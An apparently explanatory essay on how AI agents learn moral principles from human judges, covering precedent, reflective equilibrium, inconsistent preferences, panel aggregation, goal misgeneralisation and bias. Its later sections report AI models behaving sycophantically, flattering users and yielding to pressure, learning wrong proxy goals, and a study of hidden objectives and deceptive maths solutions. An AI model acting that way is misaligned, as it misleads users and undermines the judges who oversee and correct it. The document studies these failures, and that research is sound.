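The first two decisions contradict each other about whether a job outweighs a short stay. Even so, the court has to refuse Mr C's request. His only argument is his job, and the short stay outweighed the job in Mr A's case. Mrs B won with the same argument, but she had no house at home, so her case doesn't show that a job outweighs a short stay and a house together.

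Under the general rule, the test rules out a possible decision exactly when it has a *defeater* and no *supporter*. A defeater is a precedent that went the other way for a reason that is also present now, even though the reason now offered for the decision was present then too. A supporter is a precedent that went the same way for the same or a weaker reason, even though all the opposing facts present now were present then.

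This rule gives sensible answers for the bridge robot with its two contradictory verdicts. If the same situation returns, rescuing and waiting each have one defeater and one supporter, so the robot may do either. It may not ignore both people, because rescuing and waiting are the only outcomes in its case base. If the person on the bridge also cannot swim, and the designers have listed that as a reason to wait, the robot must wait. The verdict in favour of rescue no longer supports rescuing, because the judge did not weigh that fact when giving it.

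The test also takes little computation. With ten facts on each side, comparing all possible combinations would take 2²⁰ comparisons, or more than a million. Canavotto's shortcut takes at most one comparison for each precedent on the opposing side and two for each on the same side, so fifty precedents on each side would require at most 150.

If both outcomes remain permissible even though each contradicts some precedent, Canavotto suggests preferring a decision with fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. This is a reasonable tie-breaker, but it gives common situations a lot of influence. A hospital that sees a hundred routine refusals a year will collect many similar precedents, and their number is a poor measure of how strong the reasons are. Canavotto also leaves open what to do when one decision has fewer defeaters but the other has more supporters.

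### Distinguishing and overruling

Lawyers separate two ways of departing from a precedent. A court *distinguishes* a case when it accepts the earlier decision but points to a difference that justifies another outcome. The judge who lets the third patient's refusal prevail does this, changing the rule "disclose if there is a risk of harm" to "disclose if there is a risk of harm, unless a competent patient refuses". On the traditional view, a court that distinguishes a case may only narrow the earlier rule, and the narrower rule must still give the right result in the earlier case. The therapist's new rule meets both conditions because it only adds an exception, and the exception does not apply to the first patient, who did not refuse.

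A court *overrules* a case when it rejects the earlier decision itself. Horty and Bench-Capon leave this option out of their model. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) adds overruling to a related model by recording which courts bind which others and when each case was decided. Overruled cases lose their force, as do cases decided *per incuriam*, meaning through an oversight such as missing a binding precedent. The paper also works out when court rank and decision date are enough to give a single answer where binding precedents conflict.

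An AI system could use a similar hierarchy. A user's correction might stand until an ethics panel reviews it, and the panel's newer decisions might replace its older ones. This would settle most direct contradictions by authority, but the panel may still be wrong.

Deleting an overruled case does not undo its effect on later verdicts. Suppose the panel decides that the therapist should have kept the first patient's secret because a promise outweighs the risk. If the designers delete only that case, the second patient's case remains as a precedent for ranking the risk above the promise, even though the judge ranked them that way only to follow the first case. The designers should therefore record which verdicts a judge reached independently and which merely followed an earlier one.

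*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) treats how strongly old verdicts should bind as a question that courts and AI developers share. Precedent has a special force because it makes judges follow some decisions they disagree with. If a judge could drop a precedent simply by disagreeing with it, patients in the same position would get different treatment depending on which judge was on duty. But US courts do not treat precedent as absolute, and an agent's designers have an additional reason for flexibility, because the first verdicts are made when nobody has much experience of what the agent does.

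The agent should not overrule its judge. If it could reject any correction that conflicted with its case base, it could reject the feedback needed to fix an early mistake. A safer approach is for the agent to report the conflict, show the judge both cases and ask whether they differ. The judge must then either distinguish the old case or overrule it, which requires some idea of when a considered verdict should be overturned.

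### Reflective equilibrium

In an influential discussion of logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman argued that when a rule conflicts with an inference, we keep whichever one we refuse to give up and change or reject the other. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the resulting state reflective equilibrium.

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) describes how reflective equilibrium works. People start with moral judgements, set aside those made in haste, under pressure or from self-interest, and look for principles that explain the rest. When a principle and a judgement conflict, either may change. Rawls, for instance, limits the plausible principle that it is just to do whatever the majority wants, because it conflicts with the firm judgement that everyone has a right to freedom of conscience. In *wide*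 reflective equilibrium, a version that Norman Daniels developed, judgements and principles must also fit what we know from psychology, the social sciences and elsewhere. If research shows that a judgement depends on the wording of the question, we have reason to trust it less.

Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun turned the method into a formal model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). It describes a person's view as a set of commitments, which are the statements the person accepts, together with a theory, which is a set of principles. Each such view receives a score:

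score = *a* × account + *s* × systematicity + *f* × faithfulness.

*Account* measures how well the theory fits the current commitments. *Systematicity* is higher when few principles have many consequences. *Faithfulness* measures how much of the initial commitments survives. The weights *a*, *s* and *f* add up to 1. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start with the initial commitments.
2. Choose the theory that does best on account and systematicity.
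3. Adjust the commitments to do best on account and faithfulness.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

A simplified version shows when giving up an old verdict scores better than keeping it. A judge has decided five disclosure cases, and the principle "disclose serious risks" fits four of them. A second principle, written for the fifth case, would cover it. Let account be the share of current verdicts that the principles reproduce, and faithfulness the share of original verdicts that the judge keeps. Systematicity is 1 for one principle and ½ for two. The score is the sum of account, systematicity and faithfulness, weighted by *a*, *s* and *f*. If the judge keeps every verdict and uses both principles, the score is *a* + ½*s* + *f*. If the judge gives up the fifth verdict and uses only the first principle, it is *a* + *s* + 0.8*f*. Giving up the verdict scores higher only if faithfulness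 has less than two and a half times the weight of systematicity.

The procedure doesn't always find the view with the highest score. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, giving up the fifth verdict would score 0.96 and keeping it would score 0.90. But in step 2 the judge still holds all five verdicts, so two principles score 0.70 and one principle scores only 0.68. The judge picks two principles, finds that every verdict now fits, and stops at 0.90. A judge who never tries removing an awkward verdict may keep it only because a special principle was available to account for it.

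The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but choosing the weights is still a moral decision. Someone who thinks ethics is fundamentally simple will give more weight to systematicity, while someone who trusts judgements about particular cases will give more to faithfulness. In this example, the score also counts all five verdicts equally, although a judge may be certain of one and barely convinced of another.

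### Applying the idea to language models

Brophy argues that AI developers already do something similar to reflective equilibrium when they collect judgements, write principles, test the model and revise its training. For Brophy, the main difference is that Constitutional AI adjusts the model to fit fixed principles, whereas reflective equilibrium would also let troubling cases change the principles. This criticism has become weaker since 2025, because Anthropic has replaced its constitution and OpenAI changed parts of its Model Spec after consulting the public. But the developers decide when to revise their principles, and no procedure obliges them to reconsider a principle when enough verdicts count against it.

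Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, go further and have the language model itself search for coherence. They note that earlier formal models of reflective equilibrium used very simple sets of beliefs and usually involved no learning. In their method, a set of answers is coherent if the model assigns the whole set a high probability, so that each answer is easy to predict from the others. The algorithm repeatedly picks a question at random and has the model answer it again, given its current answers to all the other questions.

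In their example, a model predicts which sauces somebody uses. For burgers, it gives mayonnaise a probability of 30 percent and mustard 35 percent. For fries, it gives mayonnaise 30 percent and ketchup 35 percent. But it also predicts that people who use mayonnaise for one will use it for the other, so mayonnaise for both has a probability of 30 percent, while mustard with ketchup has only 17.5 percent. The most coherent pair is therefore mayonnaise for both, even though mayonnaise is not the favourite for either food alone.

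On school-level maths problems, the accuracy of a model with one billion parameters rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent after 40 rounds, without the model seeing any correct answers. On questions outside the set it was working on, its accuracy rose from about 30 to 40 percent. Coherence also helped to expose deception. When a very small model directly assessed GPT-5's solutions to maths problems, it rated the deliberately misleading ones above the honest ones. The honest ones scored higher on a measure of how well solutions to related problems fitted together.

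These results make it plausible that checking whether many answers agree can reveal errors that no single answer shows. They are weaker evidence that this works for moral judgements, because a false step in mathematics tends to contradict the model's other answers, whereas a moral mistake may be consistent with them.

### Can coherence preserve a shared error?

Critics of reflective equilibrium, such as R. M. Hare and Richard Brandt, objected that the method treats people's intuitions as credible without justification and then makes them coherent. For example, a group of judges might all treat a psychiatric diagnosis as a reason to disregard a patient's refusal. Their verdicts would never contradict one another, and one short principle would explain them all. The reason model would accept every decision, and the formal score would be excellent. An agent that learned from this case base would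 consistently disregard such patients' refusals.

Defenders reply that people should first filter out judgements made in anger or for personal gain, but the judges in the example may have been calm, careful and disinterested. The wider version of the method allows a better reply. If research finds that many patients with a diagnosis understand their choices as well as anyone else, the judges have evidence, independent of their own verdicts, against their shared assumption. Daniels required background theories to have this kind of independent support. But somebody has to look for the evidence, and judges whose cases all agree will see little reason to.

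Qiu and colleagues reply that a language model's search for coherence is constrained by its training data, which rule out most views that are coherent but false, such as conspiracy theories. They add that people came to see slavery as wrong partly because it was inconsistent with the idea of universal human rights. This fairly describes one way to resolve the inconsistency. Many defenders of slavery instead denied that those rights applied to the people they enslaved, which also made their view more consistent. Coherence required some belief to change, but it didn't determine which one.

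The training data may also contain the error. Qiu and colleagues warn that if the model that measures coherence slightly misrepresents what people value, pursuing coherence too far can lead arbitrarily far from those values. They recommend stopping once the desired property starts to decline. Developers can do this in mathematics, where they can count correct answers, but with moral verdicts they would need an independent judge to detect the decline. The danger is more than theoretical, because the four-billion-parameter model that learned from its own moral arguments became more consistent without becoming a better judge.

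Another objection is that people who start from different judgements may reach different equilibria, each coherent. Brophy replies that we can compare these equilibria as scientists compare theories, by how much they explain and how well they fit the evidence. This test would count against the judges who ignored the research on psychiatric patients. It helps less if two groups accept all the same evidence and still disagree about whether a competent refusal outweighs a risk of death.

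When the judges share an error, the most practical remedy is to add verdicts from people who had no part in the original case base, especially those whose interests it has ranked lower. A panel that has always overridden psychiatric patients' refusals could ask some of those patients to judge the same cases. If their verdicts differ, the case base will contain the contradiction it had been missing, and the judges can work to resolve it.

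## Handling judges who change their minds or disagree

Even a single judge may give contradictory verdicts on the same case when shown it twice, a week apart. An agent that asks only once cannot detect this, and it stores a ranking that the judge might have reversed on another day.

### How often people change their answers

Some of the researchers behind the kidney interviews later ran a much larger survey, reported in *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025). Participants saw pairs of imaginary patients and chose who should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as years of life gained and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs, and sessions were about two days apart. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts reordered each time so that people would not recognise them. The results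 cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven facts favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. They changed their answers more often when the facts were evenly split, when they took more facts into account and, to a smaller degree, when they thought for longer.

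*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study, found much the same after questioning 112 people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People changed their answers 10 to 18 percent of the time on controversial pairs of patients, but repeated them about 99 percent of the time on pairs where nearly everybody chose the same patient. A window also asked most participants to confirm each choice, and they changed it in fewer than 2 percent of trials, so misclicks explain very little of the instability.

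Judges also change their minds in cases that don't involve kidneys. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and repeated them a week later. Depending on the dilemma, 8 to 20 percent of people moved from one side of the scale to the other, and more than half of the participants did so at least once.

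These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the kidney studies measure how often a person departs from their usual answer, while the dilemma study measures how often two answers differ. If each answer departs from the usual one with probability *p*, independently of the others, two answers differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The dilemma study's average of 14 percent then corresponds to a *p* of about 8 percent. In a kidney case with a *p* of 14 percent, two answers would differ 24 percent of the time.

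Unstable judges are also harder to learn from. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each session to see whether a person's way of deciding had changed as well as their answers. They then trained AI models to predict people's choices. When each model was trained on one person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable in both respects than for people stable in both. With a single model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, but that model predicted every group less accurately.

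### Fatigue or moral learning

Participants who gave steady answers to the repeated pairs tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired and looking only at whatever stood out, in which case an agent should learn from their early answers. Or they may have worked out what they cared about by deciding case after case, in which case the agent should learn from their later answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which happened from choices alone, even with hundreds from the same person.

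Repeating a case more than once helps distinguish a change of mind from a slip, because a considered change should last. If a judge's first two answers differ only because one was a slip, the slip is as likely to have come first as second, so the third answer has an even chance of matching either. After a real change of mind, the third answer should usually match the second.

Longer sequences of answers make it easier to distinguish a change of mind from slips. Suppose a judge answers "wait, wait, wait, rescue, rescue, rescue" to the same bridge case, and 15 percent of answers are slips. If the judge's view never changed, the probability of this exact sequence is 0.85³ × 0.15³, or about 0.2 percent. If the judge changed their mind after the third answer, it is 0.85⁶, or about 38 percent. The change could have come at any of five points, so for a fair comparison we divide the second figure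 by five. The result still favours a change of mind by about 36 to 1.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of their participants back for a third session. People who had changed an answer between the first two sessions were more likely than others to change again. Only 16 percent of participants said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. The question covered only thinking done outside the study, so it would have missed anyone whose view changed on rereading the dilemma. Even so, most of the reversals look more like wavering than learning.

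A designer can also check whether the judge's priorities have shifted across cases. If a judge has begun to put a patient's refusal above the risk of harm in one case after another, the judge's priorities have probably changed. But a single session gives only a rough estimate of how much weight someone puts on each consideration, so the weights may appear to change when the answers are merely noisy. In the kidney survey, the people whose weights changed most also answered faster than others whose answers were equally unsteady, which does not suggest that they were carefully revising their views.

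People can give reasons for choices they never made, so asking the judge for a reason is a less reliable remedy than it seems. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare chatbot replies and explain their choices. Four times per person, the page asking for the explanation presented the rejected reply as the chosen one, and participants failed to object 91 percent of the time. One person praised the substituted reply for "specific and accurate information", although it described Lucifer as a planet. People notice such swaps more often when the subject is their own moral attitudes, but earlier experiments found immediate detection in only 33 to 50 percent of trials.

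Wu also cites experiments in which a swapped choice influenced people's later choices. A lasting change of mind can therefore come from being misled, so persistence alone doesn't prove that the judge has learned something.

The best check is probably to show the judge both verdicts with the reasons given for each, without revealing which is newer, and ask which one they stand by. The wording must be neutral, especially if the judge is a language model. When Wu put explicit pressure on models to abandon a preference they had just stated, the typical model gave way 91 percent of the time. If the judge stands by neither verdict, the agent should leave these two reasons unranked.

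### Answers made up on the spot

Fatigue and learning both presuppose that the judge had a view in the first place. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many recorded preferences have no such view behind them. They distinguish four kinds of answer:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone with no opinion, who replies because the task demands it.
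- A *constructed preference* is one that the person puts together on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the procedure, such as a confusing task or a rater who didn't read carefully.
- A *genuine preference* holds up over time and under different wordings.

Researchers found 44 instances in one public dataset where the same person rated an identical exchange at least 15 points differently on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

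Almost everyone has some opinion about a drowning, so non-attitudes are probably rarer in serious moral cases than in greetings. Constructed preferences are probably common, because few people have a ready-made view on what an AI therapist should do with a patient's location. These answers are worth keeping because they still show which considerations the judge finds relevant, but a designer shouldn't turn one of them into a firm ranking. Letting judges say they have no view would also help. When survey researchers add a "don't know" option, the distribution of answers changes a lot.

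Inconsistent answers may also lean in one direction. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, the less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of the requests. Averaging more such answers would not cancel the lean. But the figures don't prove that the consistent raters were right, since someone who rates every request at 100 is perfectly consistent.

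### What repetition can correct

If slips are independent, asking again works very well. Say each answer is wrong 15 percent of the time, where "wrong" means that it differs from the verdict the judge would reach on careful reflection. A majority of three answers is wrong if at least two are:

3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ ≈ 0.061.

So the error falls from 15 percent to about 6 percent, and to about 3 percent with five answers. The table compares this with two less favorable situations. In one, the judge is also wrong 15 percent of the time, but in 5 percent of cases a fixed bias produces the wrong answer every time. In the other, the judge faces a kind of case that they get wrong 60 percent of the time.

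| Answers per case | Independent slips | Partly a fixed bias | Usually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 15.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 7.9% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 5.9% | 68.3% |

Repeating the question can never bring the second judge's error below 5 percent, and it increases the third judge's error. The same reasoning applies to a panel. If five judges all disregard the refusals of psychiatric patients, asking all five produces the same mistake as asking one, but with the appearance of agreement.

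A judge's repeated answers also have to be far enough apart in time to be independent. *Measuring the crowd within again* reports an experiment in which people guessed the answers to general knowledge questions twice. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than one guess, and averaging helped more when the second guess came three weeks later. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) had people estimate how many stars they had seen on a screen. After practice with feedback, people gave nearly the same estimate every time, so averaging their own answers no longer helped, but averaging across people still did. Both experiments used factual questions. If the results carry over to moral questions, asking an experienced ethicist again adds little when they always give the same verdict, and the money would be better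 spent on a second ethicist.

People almost always give the same answer when asked about an easy case twice, so designers can save repeat questions for hard cases. Errors in hard cases also do the most damage. Wu trained reward models, which predict people's choices, on comparisons with some of the choices reversed. Reversing the least clear 30 percent of choices wiped out nearly all of what the models learned, while reversing the clearest 30 percent left most of it intact.

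One way to use a panel is to trust some members more than others. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) combines the moral scores of several language models according to their estimated reliability, then adjusts models that stray from the consensus. The adjustment is sensible if models stray because of errors, but harmful if the one dissenting model accounts for something that the others all miss.

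### A consistent panel with an inconsistent verdict

A panel can contradict itself even when every member reasons perfectly. Suppose three judges review the robot that waited at the bridge. They agree that waiting was wrong if and only if the swimmer was in real danger and the robot had a safe way to help.

| | Was the swimmer in real danger? | Was there a safe way to help? | Was waiting wrong? |
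|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both grounds for "wrong" but rejects the verdict that follows from them. If the robot receives all three majority answers, it has to learn that waiting was permissible even though the case meets every condition for waiting to be wrong. This pattern is now known as the *discursive dilemma*, and modern research on it grew out of legal scholars' work on courts with several judges.

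When a decision rests on three grounds, a majority can accept each ground even though everyone opposes the decision. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. Each worker will agree only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss is bearable. Each rejects a different one of these claims, so every claim has a majority of two to one, but all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

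List and Pettit prove that the trouble isn't limited to majority voting. Suppose a panel has to judge at least two separate claims and whether both are true together. No procedure can meet all these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of judgements, as long as each member is consistent.
- It treats all members equally.
- It decides every question by the same rule, looking only at the members' answers to that question.
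- The panel always reaches a complete and consistent set of judgements that includes whatever follows from them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a later, stronger result by Dietrich and List. They considered procedures that settle each question separately, respect unanimous answers and always give a complete and consistent result. For sets of questions like the one about the bridge, the only such procedure lets one fixed person decide everything. A panel therefore has to give up at least one of these conditions or let one person decide, and its designers should choose which before the first awkward case arrives.

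### What a panel can give up

The panel can vote on the reasons and derive the verdict from them. The robot on the bridge would learn that waiting was wrong, and why. This method suits an agent that needs reasons, but in the example of the workers it imposes a decision that nobody supports. The judges also have to agree on what counts as a reason and what as a conclusion. List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. A judge who is certain that waiting was wrong may infer that the danger must have been serious enough.

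Alternatively, the panel can vote on the verdict alone. The robot then learns that waiting was permissible but gets no agreed reason, because the majority's reasons are incompatible. Judge 2 thought there was no safe way to help, and Judge 3 thought there was no real danger.

If there are facts about whether each ground holds, the two methods make different mistakes. Suppose each judge is right about each ground 85 percent of the time, independently. When both grounds hold, and the act is therefore wrong, three judges reach the right verdict 88 percent of the time if they vote on each ground and 81 percent if they vote on the verdict. When only one ground holds, and the act is not wrong, voting on the verdict is slightly better, with 96 percent correct against 94. A panel that worries more about missing wrong acts than about condemning innocent ones should therefore vote on the grounds.

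Deliberation can also make the majority's judgments consistent, even if the judges don't fully agree. They only need to be able to line up from left to right so that, on every question, all those who say yes stand to one side of all those who say no. With an odd number of judges, the majority then always sides with the judge in the middle, whose views are consistent. The three judges at the bridge can't be lined up this way, but they could be if discussion persuaded Judge 3 that the swimmer was in danger. The majority would then find that waiting was wrong. But discussion may also push people further apart, and a confident speaker can spread a mistake to the whole panel.

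A panel can also require more than a simple majority and leave some questions open. With three connected questions, requiring more than two thirds of the votes rules out contradictions. For three judges, that means they must be unanimous. The bridge panel would then answer none of its questions, and the robot would learn nothing from the case. This may be the right outcome for a doubtful reproach, but the robot will learn very slowly from a panel that is rarely unanimous. Many organisations instead let a chair or board resolve a contradiction, subject to appeal.

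Finally, designers can keep separate principles for separate groups instead of looking for a single answer. Pooling judgements can give badly misleading results even when the questions are not connected. Suppose nurses and engineers each review two policies for the robot, but review different numbers of cases.

| | Approve "rescue first" | Approve "wait first" |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 9 of 10 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
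| Engineers | 30 of 100 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Pooled | 39 of 110 (35%) | 82 of 110 (75%) |

Both groups prefer "rescue first", but "wait first" comes out well ahead in the pooled figures because the lenient nurses reviewed most of the cases about waiting. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods for pooling moral evaluations from different contexts can make the related error of rejecting an option that everyone prefers.

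Separate principles avoid this and preserve real differences of opinion. Two clinics could reasonably give their AI therapists different rules about when to involve a patient's family. This doesn't help when members of both groups share a bridge, because the robot can follow only one policy at a time. Somebody must also decide who belongs to which group, and whether a group may adopt a principle that harms people outside it.

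### Which case to ask about next

Good judges are expensive, so researchers often let an algorithm choose the questions. This is called *active learning*, and it works as follows:

1. The judge answers a question, such as which of two patients should get the kidney.
2. The algorithm fits a model to all the answers so far.
3. It picks the question whose answer should tell it most. One version picks the comparison that the current model finds hardest to call. A Bayesian version keeps many plausible models and looks for a question on which they disagree.
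4. It repeats these steps until it runs out of questions.

Choosing questions well can greatly reduce how many the judge has to answer. Suppose a robot should wait at the bridge only if the swimmer can hold out for at least a certain time, and there are 16 possible thresholds. If the robot always asks about the middle of the remaining range, it needs only four answers.

In a binary search for the judge's threshold, each answer permanently rules out half of the remaining range. If each answer is wrong 15 percent of the time, the chance that all four answers in a four-question search are right is 0.85⁴, or 52 percent. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 78 percent but takes twelve answers. Asking five times raises it to 90 percent and takes twenty. The true odds are probably worse, because the search soon reaches cases near the threshold, which the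 judge finds hardest and answers least consistently.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested how much such problems matter. They simulated judges who answered up to 50 questions, and compared active learning with asking random questions. Three kinds of trouble removed much or all of its advantage:

- The judge changed their priorities partway through. With ten relevant facts and a change after 20 or 30 questions, active learning often did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse. It had chosen its questions to suit priorities the judge no longer had.
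- The judge decided in a way that the model couldn't represent. An example is a judge who follows if-then rules, such as giving priority to anyone over 50, when the algorithm assumes that every fact has a fixed weight.
- The judge's weights varied from one question to the next. Active learning then had an advantage only if the variation was small.

It still helped when the judge's priorities were steady and the slips came mainly in close cases. When only five facts were relevant, the Bayesian version also recovered from most changes of mind within about 20 questions. The simulations don't show which of these conditions real judges meet, but the kidney surveys and interviews suggest that many people would fail to meet at least one.

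Designers can let the algorithm choose some questions, draw others at random, and repeat a few hard ones weeks later. The random ones test whether the model can predict answers to questions the algorithm did not choose. The repeats show whether the judge's views have changed since the search began. If they have, the early answers may be leading the algorithm to ask the wrong questions.

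## How an agent comes to learn the wrong principle

An agent can learn a wrong principle even from a consistent and honest judge. A delivery robot that has gone a month without a correction may have learned the principle the judge meant, or a different one that happened to require the same actions. The error can come from what the robot perceives, the cases it encounters, the judge, or the training, and each needs a different fix.

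### A fact the agent cannot represent

A robot can describe situations only with the labels "on the bridge" and "drowning". In one case, someone blocks the bridge while a swimmer in a life jacket struggles below, and the judge wants the robot to wait because the swimmer will stay afloat. In an otherwise identical case, the swimmer has no life jacket, and the judge wants the robot to hurry. The robot has no label for life jackets, so it describes both cases the same way.

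In Baum and colleagues' design, every correction has to give one of the existing labels as its reason. The judge on Monday wants to say "wait, because of the life jacket", but the closest reason the system accepts is "wait, because someone is on the bridge", so the robot learns to put waiting first for every swimmer.

More feedback won't fix this. If 30 percent of swimmers wear life jackets, a robot that always hurries is wrong in 30 percent of these conflicts, and one that always waits is wrong in 70 percent. No rule that uses only the two labels can be wrong in fewer than 30 percent of them.

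A designer can suspect that the agent's descriptions are missing a fact when the judge gives opposite verdicts on cases the agent describes identically, and stands by both verdicts after reviewing the recordings. The designer can fix this by adding a label for the difference, much as GenEth's ethicists add a duty. The robot will also need a way to detect life jackets, and somebody will have to relabel the old cases, which is possible only if the system kept the recordings and not just the labels.

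### Two features that always occur together

Suppose the robot trains in a harbour where the only people who ever fall in are dock workers in orange jackets. "Rescue people who are drowning" and "go to orange jackets in the water" then require the same acts. A robot that learned the second principle will act correctly throughout training but fail to rescue a child in a blue coat.

*Goal misgeneralisation* is when an AI learns a goal that appears correct in training but turns out to be wrong in use. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that this can happen even if the designers specify the goal perfectly. In the standard example, an agent in a video game was rewarded only for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the end. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et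 al., 2026) mentions a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture. Dargasz's robot that waited for people to fall in at one fixed spot made a similar mistake.

An agent can fail because it lacks skill or because it pursues the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares game levels in which the intended goal and a substitute call for the same behaviour with levels in which they call for different behaviour. Nearly all the agents did well on the first kind. On the second kind, agents that scored badly on the intended goal tended to score well on the substitute, so they had kept their skills but were using them for the wrong purpose. A moral agent needs the same kind of test. If the robot swims expertly past the child to fetch a floating orange jacket, more swimming practice won't help,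 because the robot already has the skill and is pursuing the wrong goal.

The obvious remedy is to train on cases in which the features don't occur together, but a few such cases may have little effect. If 10 of 1,000 training cases involve a swimmer without an orange jacket, a robot that follows jackets still gets 99 percent right, so training puts little pressure on it to change. Training for *minimax regret* increases the pressure. An agent's regret in a case is the best possible score minus its own score, and the method tries to minimize the agent's largest regret. If a rescue scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the jacket-following robot has an average regret of only 0.01 but a maximum regret of 1, so training concentrates on the ten cases it was getting wrong. The method still depends on someone or something producing cases with a swimmer who has no orange jacket.

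A judge's stated reason can separate the features after one correction, as long as the robot recognises drowning by something other than jackets.

### What silence leaves uncorrected

Another robot always stops at the foot of the bridge to recover, because the climb there drains its battery. By the time it moves on, whoever was crossing has reached the other side, so the judge thinks the robot is being considerate and says nothing. When its owner fits a bigger battery, the robot no longer stops and starts knocking people into the water.

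The judge that Baum and colleagues describe would also have missed this, because it assesses only the act and not what led to it. The pause was externally justified, since there was a good reason to wait, but the robot did not have that reason. Their judge also names only one obligation at a time, so a robot that breaks two at once has to break the unnamed one again to learn about it.

Human judges also miss wrongs. If a judge watches one act in five and notices 80 percent of the wrongs in the acts they watch, they have a 16 percent chance of correcting any given wrong. A robot that repeats the same wrong ten times then has a 17 percent chance (0.84¹⁰) of never being corrected. For a wrong that nobody can see, such as a therapy assistant secretly passing on a patient's data, that chance is 100 percent.

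Designers can detect the problem by searching the agent's records for approved acts in morally important situations where none of its moral rules applied. The search would immediately find the case of the robot on the bridge, which paused in front of people every day but has no rule about people. Designers can then change the fact that might be causing the good behaviour, here by charging the battery, and check whether the robot still pauses.

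The feedback should also distinguish actions the judge checked and found acceptable from actions the judge didn't check. An agent that treats both as approved will become most confident about the kinds of actions its judge checks least.

### A judge who is wrong

An agent that learns perfectly from a mistaken judge learns the judge's mistakes. Delphi, a model the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, is the best-known early example of this risk. It learned from the judgements of crowd workers, so if most of them shared a prejudice about some kind of case, training treated the prejudiced answer as correct. Testing Delphi on more answers from the same workers couldn't expose the problem, because a model that had learned the prejudice would match those answers too.

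Many researchers now take moral verdicts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) reports that commenters there tend to be more understanding when they share the poster's gender or are close in age.

When every group favours its own, the biases cancel out only if the groups are equally large. Suppose young and old commenters each blame people of their own age 40 percent of the time and others 60 percent of the time, for the same behaviour. If 80 percent of the commenters are young, commenters overall blame young posters 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44 percent of the time and old posters 56 percent of the time. An agent trained on these verdicts would learn that older people are more often at fault, even though both groups of judges were equally biased. Giving the two groups equal weight brings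 both figures to 50 percent.

A designer can check for such a bias by showing the judge the same case with a morally irrelevant detail changed, such as the poster's age, and keeping only verdicts that stay the same. This would have caught the commenters' bias, but it still takes judges from outside the original group to catch a shared mistake about something morally relevant, like the one about psychiatric patients' refusals.

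### Learning what pleases the judge

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) compares the problem with *King Lear*. Lear divides his kingdom according to how much his daughters love him, and they know he is assessing them. An agent that depends on a judge's approval is in the same position, since it can earn approval by doing right or by learning to say what the judge likes to hear.

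Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery *sycophancy*, and they have found a lot of it in the moral advice that AI models give. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. A 2025 preprint with the same title reports that on Reddit posts where the human consensus blamed the poster, models took the poster's side 51 percent of the time on average. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which introduced a widely used test of sycophancy, found that models built for reasoning were no better at these verdicts.

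In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues found that even one conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and make amends. A sycophantic agent whose users are also its judges therefore changes the people who will give it feedback next.

Language models can often judge an act better when they have no user to please. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent assessments of an act with what they told the user who had done it. The answers to users shifted towards agreement or taking no position.

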